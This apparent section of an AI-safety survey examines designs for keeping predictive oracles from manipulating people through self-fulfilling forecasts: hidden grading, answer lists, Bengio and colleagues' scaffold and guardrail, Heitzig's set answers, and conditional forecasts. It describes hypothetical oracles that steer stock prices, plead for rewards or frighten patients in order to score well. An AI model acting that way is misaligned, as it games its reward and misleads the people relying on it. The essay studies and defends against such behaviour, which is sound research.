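*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes the draw as a coin toss between a "read mode" and a "reward mode". *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a causal diagram to confirm that the oracle's reward no longer depends on the world in which people read its answer. A contributor to the forum thread *problems with counterfactual oracles* notes that the design doesn't depend on an analysis of manipulation, only on the assumption that manipulation increases the oracle's reward when people read a graded answer. This is an advantage because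 definitions of manipulation differ so much.

Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) equates the design with a familiar way of training a model on live data. A company could hold back a random sample of its forecasts and update its model only on those. Han and colleagues' FutureWorld system already does something close to this by storing its forecasts until the results come in.

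Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies, whose profits would be the whole numbers from 0 to 25 if nobody saw a forecast. A small neural network learned to predict each company's profit using only the rounds in which its forecast was hidden. Its error in those rounds fell to zero.

The network's published forecasts still had errors, because publishing a forecast changed the profit. A company that would have made 25 makes 32.5 after the network announces 25. Across all 26 companies, a network that predicts every baseline profit perfectly has a mean squared error of about 19 on its published forecasts, or a typical miss of about 4.4.

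The experiment shows the design's drawbacks better than its safety. Its small network output only one number and had no trick available, so the experiment couldn't show whether hidden grading would restrain a more capable system. Armstrong's later simulation did include a trick, and the counterfactual oracle did not use it.

### What hidden grading costs

Heitzig objects that a counterfactual question is about the wrong situation. If the founder asks how likely she is to succeed assuming she never learns the answer, that assumption becomes false once she reads the answer, and so the answer becomes false too.

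This objection is serious when people want to know what will happen after they hear the forecast, but less so when they want to know whether to act. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask about risks want predictions that lead them to prevent the predicted outcome. For the patients whose risk of low blood pressure is 80% without treatment and 30% with it, a counterfactual oracle will forecast 80% if doctors treat only after a warning, and the doctors will then treat. Unlike an oracle graded on its published forecasts, it has no incentive to say 60% to keep them from acting.

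However, each erasure withholds a warning. If a hospital hides one forecast in a hundred, ten of every 1,000 such patients get no warning, and low blood pressure develops in about five more patients than if the doctors had seen every forecast. Hiding fewer forecasts would reduce this harm but also slow the oracle's learning. Long-range questions are also a problem, because a hidden forecast about the next ten years has to stay hidden for ten years.

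The automated system must also be able to check the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle can learn to answer this only if somebody tries the treatment when the answer is hidden.

Holtman proposes a version that never withholds a real answer. The oracle works out which answer would score best in an imagined world where people see a blank screen, then displays that answer in the real one. This avoids the missed warnings, but the method depends on how well the oracle can predict what people do without an answer, which may never appear in its records. Holtman suggests learning this from occasions when people received answers to unrelated questions.

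If there are several oracles, people might respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle predicts this, its best answer describes a world in which people read the second one's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again, but this rule would be hard to enforce if competing companies each ran their own oracle.

Suppose two companies forecast the prospects of many startups like the founder's, and each independently hides one answer in ten. When the first company hides its forecast, people still read the second company's forecast nine times out of ten. If they react to one forecast as they would to two identical ones, both oracles will settle where

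p = 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × f(p).

Starting from 0.4, that is about 0.16. Neither oracle gains anything from its own influence, but each learns from outcomes that the other's forecasts have made worse. If both companies used the same random draw, they would hide their answers at the same time, and both oracles would keep forecasting 0.4.

Hidden grading would remove the reward for manipulation in the stories about the stock forecast, the dying patient, the profits of zero and ten million, and SUPERINT. The plea for zeros would stop working too, because no one would see it in the answers that are graded. But hidden grading wouldn't fix the secretly watched stock ticker, since its developers didn't know that anyone was reading it. In the solar-cell story, the researchers would also have to stop choosing the next articles to match the answer, because an automatic routine could do this even if no one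 read the answer.

The design has two limits even in the stories it covers. An answer can still do harm by accident, as when hearing 0.4 lowers the founder's chances by nearly a quarter. Armstrong and O'Rourke also treat the oracle as maximising the reward they define. If a trained network has learned some other aim, or pleads because of a reasoning error, changing the reward may not stop it.

### Leaving no room for a message

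Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle chooses from a fixed list of answers. In the extreme case, the list is "yes" and "no". For longer answers, the developers would estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter answers. People read every answer, and the developers grade it on what happens next.

This prevents the oracle from composing a threat or an argument, but it can still choose the outcome. Suppose a well-known oracle has to name which of three companies' shares will do best next week and scores a point if it is right.

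| Company | Chance of doing best if the oracle gives no answer | Chance of doing best if the oracle names it |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 50% | 55% |
| Medium | 30% | 40% |
| Small | 20% | 80% |

A modest amount of buying can move the small company's share price a lot, so naming it is the easiest way for the oracle to be right. An oracle trained only for its score would therefore name the small company, even though the large one was the best answer before the oracle spoke.

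If naming the small company raised its chance only to 50%, the large one would remain the best answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such a question "top answer preserving". The oracle then gives the same answer as a counterfactual oracle would, even though people read it and it affects prices. When announcing an answer changes which one is best, the score rewards the oracle for knowing which outcome it can most reliably bring about, rather than for finding out what would have happened. Questions of this second kind are therefore the worst to ask, and shortening the list of possible answers doesn't make them safe, because the oracle can still manipulate the outcome by choosing among three names.

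Several short answers can also add up to a long one. If the developers trust messages of at most five bits, an oracle can choose among 32 answers. They might use two oracles to handle a question with 1,024 possible answers, with each supplying half of the code. But 32 safe answers don't guarantee that all 1,024 pairs are safe. For example, the eight letters of SUPERINT are harmless one at a time but might not be when read together.

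Armstrong and O'Rourke would therefore check and reward each part before asking for the next, and they require an oracle designed to pursue only the reward for its current answer. That may be hard to achieve, since some of Krueger and colleagues' learners acted as if planning for the next round even when they were set to ignore it.

Some questions, such as which research project deserves funding, have no outcome to check. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice along with another project picked at random, then rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice did. The people judging the projects can use their own opinion of what counts as better. They probably shouldn't know which project the oracle chose, because their trust in the oracle could affect the comparison.

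A fixed list of permitted answers would stop SUPERINT and the plea, which need a long number or free text. It would also stop the message that frightens the dying patient, unless the list included something similar. It wouldn't stop the stock forecast or the solar-cell answer, which need only a name. The forecasts of zero and ten million would remain possible if the list included those round numbers. The list wouldn't affect the watched ticker, because the people watching it read the model's ordinary predictions.

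Developers could also combine the two designs by limiting the system to a short list of answers and grading only the hidden ones. Grading only hidden answers would remove the incentive to name the small company, and the list would limit the damage if the system had some aim that grading didn't control.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The counterfactual oracle keeps learning from live events, and hides some of its answers to make this safer. Bengio and colleagues want to go further and make training independent of the effects of the predictor's answers. They fix the data before training begins and mark each record as either an established fact or something that somebody said. The predictor then has to explain why people make a claim, instead of learning to repeat it. It is trained to match the probabilities that a reasoner would reach by starting with very broad assumptions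 and updating them correctly on the data.

Their main rule bans any training signal that depends on what happens after the predictor's answers are released. Developers may not reward the predictor for such effects or use them to choose between versions of it. This excludes the selection between copies that led Krueger and colleagues' models to influence their own data. A practical drawback is that developers couldn't keep whichever version had forecast best since its release. They may add later events to a larger dataset for the next training run, but only as ordinary observations.

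The predictor still has to model how its announcements affect outcomes. Developers train it to answer questions such as "how likely is this startup to succeed if the system announces 0.4?", which treat the announcement as imposed from outside. A separate program, the scaffold, then looks for self-confirming answers. For the founder, these are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9.

The scaffold, not the predictor, chooses among the possible answers. It follows explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with the lowest predicted risk of a specified harm. The newspaper's forecast of a bank run would then be 10%, not 60% or 90%. The founder would hear 0.9 if the designers had listed business failure as a harm. Somebody still has to decide what counts as harm, but the decision is written down where others can criticise it.

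Bengio and colleagues say that if no answer would come true, the scaffold can choose one that comes close. This could be a bad rule by itself. In the blood-pressure example, a forecast of 80% misses by 50 percentage points because it leads doctors to treat the patients, while a forecast of 60% misses by only 20 points because the doctors don't treat them. The rule would choose 60%, and the patients would go without a useful treatment.

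A further check, called a guardrail, uses the predictor's own estimates of harm. It withholds an answer if publishing it, rather than staying silent, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set factor. If the chance of a bank run is 10% when the predictor stays silent, the odds are 1 to 9. A forecast that raises the chance to 90% makes the odds 9 to 1, which is 81 times higher, so a reasonable guardrail would block it.

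The guardrail wouldn't block the 60% forecast for the blood-pressure patients if doctors would also leave them untreated without a forecast. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison assumes giving no forecast is the cautious option. In such cases, the scaffold would need a rule that puts the patients' health ahead of minimizing the forecast's error.

They also try to define what it means for a predictor to have no stake in the outcome. In one example, a number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the chance of a rise equals whatever the predictor forecasts, provided the forecast is between 25% and 75%. A predictor that favoured the number 5 could forecast a 75% chance of a rise whenever the number was below 5, and 25% whenever it was above. Its forecasts would be perfectly accurate while steering the number toward 5.

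Their condition is that swapping two futures shouldn't change the predictor's behaviour if the futures differ only in ways the initial assumptions treat alike. Those assumptions treat up and down alike here, so the forecast at 3 must mirror the forecast at −3. A predictor that forecasts a 75% chance of a rise at 3 must forecast 25% at −3, so it can't steer toward 5 from both places. This rules out a preference for 5 over −5, but not every kind of steering. Bengio and colleagues point out that a predictor that always pushes the number back toward 0 satisfies the condition.

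### What the safety bound covers

Training begins with random weights, so it might by chance produce a predictor that underestimates risks in just the way that would let a harmful plan past the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues prove that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Before training, predictors can be grouped by how well they match the training target. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any of these groups, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

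The proof is short and assumes that C is finite. Showing that C and R are both small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues argue this informally. They expect C to be small because training gives no direct signal about which predictors would cause harm. They expect R to be small because they consider only harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones.

For example, Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot that has to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users before the harm occurs. If 1% of predictors made any one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10 to the power −20,000. They call the figure illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But a real predictor's errors are unlikely to be independent. One false assumption about what distresses people could cause thousands of them,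 so R might be far larger than in this calculation.

Nobody can currently calculate R or C. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim. The theorem also holds only if the guardrail is adequate when the predictor is perfect and nobody chose the data or starting assumptions to steer events. The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, agents built on top of the predictor, or interactions between several predictors.

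It also barely addresses harm from a single answer, such as the forecast of zero profit. If a dangerous answer requires only one modest error, the argument that dangerous predictors are rare is much weaker. Protection would then have to come from the training rule and the scaffold.

The training rule would remove the reward for choosing the stock forecast, the report to the dying patient, the three profit forecasts or the plea. The predictor also outputs probabilities for stated claims, so it has little room to make a plea. In the solar-cell story, naming a different material couldn't lead to easier articles, because the data are already fixed. The watched ticker is harder to deal with. People watching it couldn't distort the data during a training run, but their purchases could enter the next dataset without any record that a prediction had caused them.

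When a forecast of normal profit and a forecast of zero profit would each come true if announced, only the scaffold's rules would keep the oracle from announcing zero. Those rules don't exist yet, and neither does the predictor. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for the system, including the method of marking the data, but no finished algorithm.

### Answering with a set

Heitzig proposes reporting a set of values determined by a fixed mathematical rule, so no one has to judge which outcome is better. People still react to the answer, but Heitzig doesn't try to prevent this, because people consult an oracle to be influenced by what they learn.

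It isn't obvious when a set counts as true. Requiring only that the outcome fall inside the set would still leave the oracle a choice, because in the founder's case the set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both meet this requirement. The whole range from 0 to 1 always meets it, but gives no information about the outcome.

Heitzig's stricter condition allows for readers who narrow the answer down. Someone who hears several possible values may settle on one or a few of them and act as if the oracle had announced only those. If C is the announced set, C′ is any part of it, and f(C′) is the chance of success when people act on C′, the condition is

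C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

In other words, the set contains exactly the values that can result when readers narrow the answer. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that there is a smallest such set.

The oracle can build this set step by step. If it says nothing, the founder's chance is 0.4, so it adds 0.4 to the set. Announcing 0.4 changes the chance to 0.31, so it adds that too. Readers could act on 0.31 alone, which leads to about 0.23, or on both numbers, which leads to about 0.27. The oracle adds these values and continues until the set stops growing. Sometimes the set never stops growing but approaches a limit, and Heitzig then includes the limit as well.

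To do this, the oracle needs to know how people react to sets. Heitzig assumes that the founder reacts to the middle of the range, but that a wide range unsettles her and pulls her chance back toward 0.4. If m is the midpoint and w is the width, then

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) × f(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

The smallest set runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, with a few scattered values up to 0.40. It contains 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9, because the process starts at 0.4 and the founder's reactions only lower the value from there. Heitzig therefore proposes an even-handed version, the smallest set that meets the condition and also contains the baseline and every self-confirming value. This set runs from 0.10 to 0.90.

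Putting both sets into the formula shows how much the choice of rule matters to the founder.

| The oracle reports | Lowest value | Highest value | Her chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 0.40 |
| The smallest set | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| The even-handed set | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.41 |

The smallest set cuts the founder's chance of success almost in half. The even-handed set barely changes it but gives her very little information. Heitzig presents this as a choice for the designers to make before anyone asks a question. That stops the oracle from steering toward an outcome it happens to favour, but the result still isn't neutral for the founder, who might reasonably want a say in which rule applies to her.

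A set of answers can still be useful if readers understand it. If the founder and her investors learn that believing either 0.1 or 0.9 would make it come true, they could agree to act on 0.9. They would have to coordinate, because one investor who acts on 0.9 may achieve little if the others expect 0.1.

In practice, the oracle also has to estimate reactions to many sets that nobody will ever announce, and it can check its estimate only for the set it reports. Heitzig leaves open how it could learn the reactions to the others. Heitzig also suggests using this kind of rule to settle ties in Bengio and colleagues' scaffold, although that scaffold releases one answer rather than a set.

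This approach works best for the stories where several ordinary numbers would come true. An oracle that follows the even-handed rule can't choose between predicting a rise and a fall in share prices, or between a normal profit and zero, because it has to include both. The smallest set would probably leave out ten million and the SUPERINT number, unless ordinary reactions led from the baseline to them. The even-handed set would have to include them if they were self-confirming, so its range might be enormous. The rule applies to numbers and probabilities, so an oracle that could give only those answers couldn't produce the patient's frightening report or the plea. The rule wouldn't prevent the watched ticker or the solar-cell routine from distorting what a system learns.

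Heitzig's rule doesn't help much when the only self-confirming answer is a bad one. If the perverse donor reacts no more extremely to a range than to the individual numbers in it, the interval version of the rule gives a range of £0 to £1,000,000. That is better than a prediction of £0, but the charity would still have to guess what the donor will do after hearing the range.

### Asking about each choice separately

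If a forecast affects the outcome only through a decision, the oracle can forecast what would follow each decision. "Many cases without social distancing, few with it" remains correct whoever reads it. Boeken and colleagues prove that such a forecast always exists if the listed decisions account for all the forecast's influence. Ordinary scoring can still reward lies about the options nobody takes, so they also suggest rewarding the forecaster according to how well the user's decision turns out, with a bonus for accuracy too small to change the decision. This requires writing down what the user values. If the oracle answers honestly, the method would prevent the forecast of zero, because the oracle would tell the owner that the company will make about $100,000 if he carries on. It would also tell him that ten million depends on one risky project. The patient would hear what happens with and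 without treatment. However, a rule about what to forecast doesn't stop a system from writing something frightening or begging for zeros.

Hudson rewards honesty by having two or more predictors compete, with each one's score reduced by the average score of the others. A predictor then gains nothing by steering the user toward a more predictable action, because this raises its rivals' scores just as much. Suppose two predictors both tell the patient the earlier lie, that treatment A works 20% of the time instead of 50%. If one switches to the truth and the patient follows the more favourable forecast for each treatment, the patient takes A and the honest predictor beats its rival by 0.09 on the Brier score. In Hudson's small simulation, models trained this way became more accurate about all eight actions, and the user's results kept improving. The main proof assumes that all the predictors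 know the same things. The list of actions must also be detailed enough, because if a diner asks only which restaurant to choose, a predictor can still influence what she orders. Competition would make the honest forecasts to the company owner more reliable, but neither method does much about the stock forecast, whose effect depends on thousands of traders' decisions, which no user could list.
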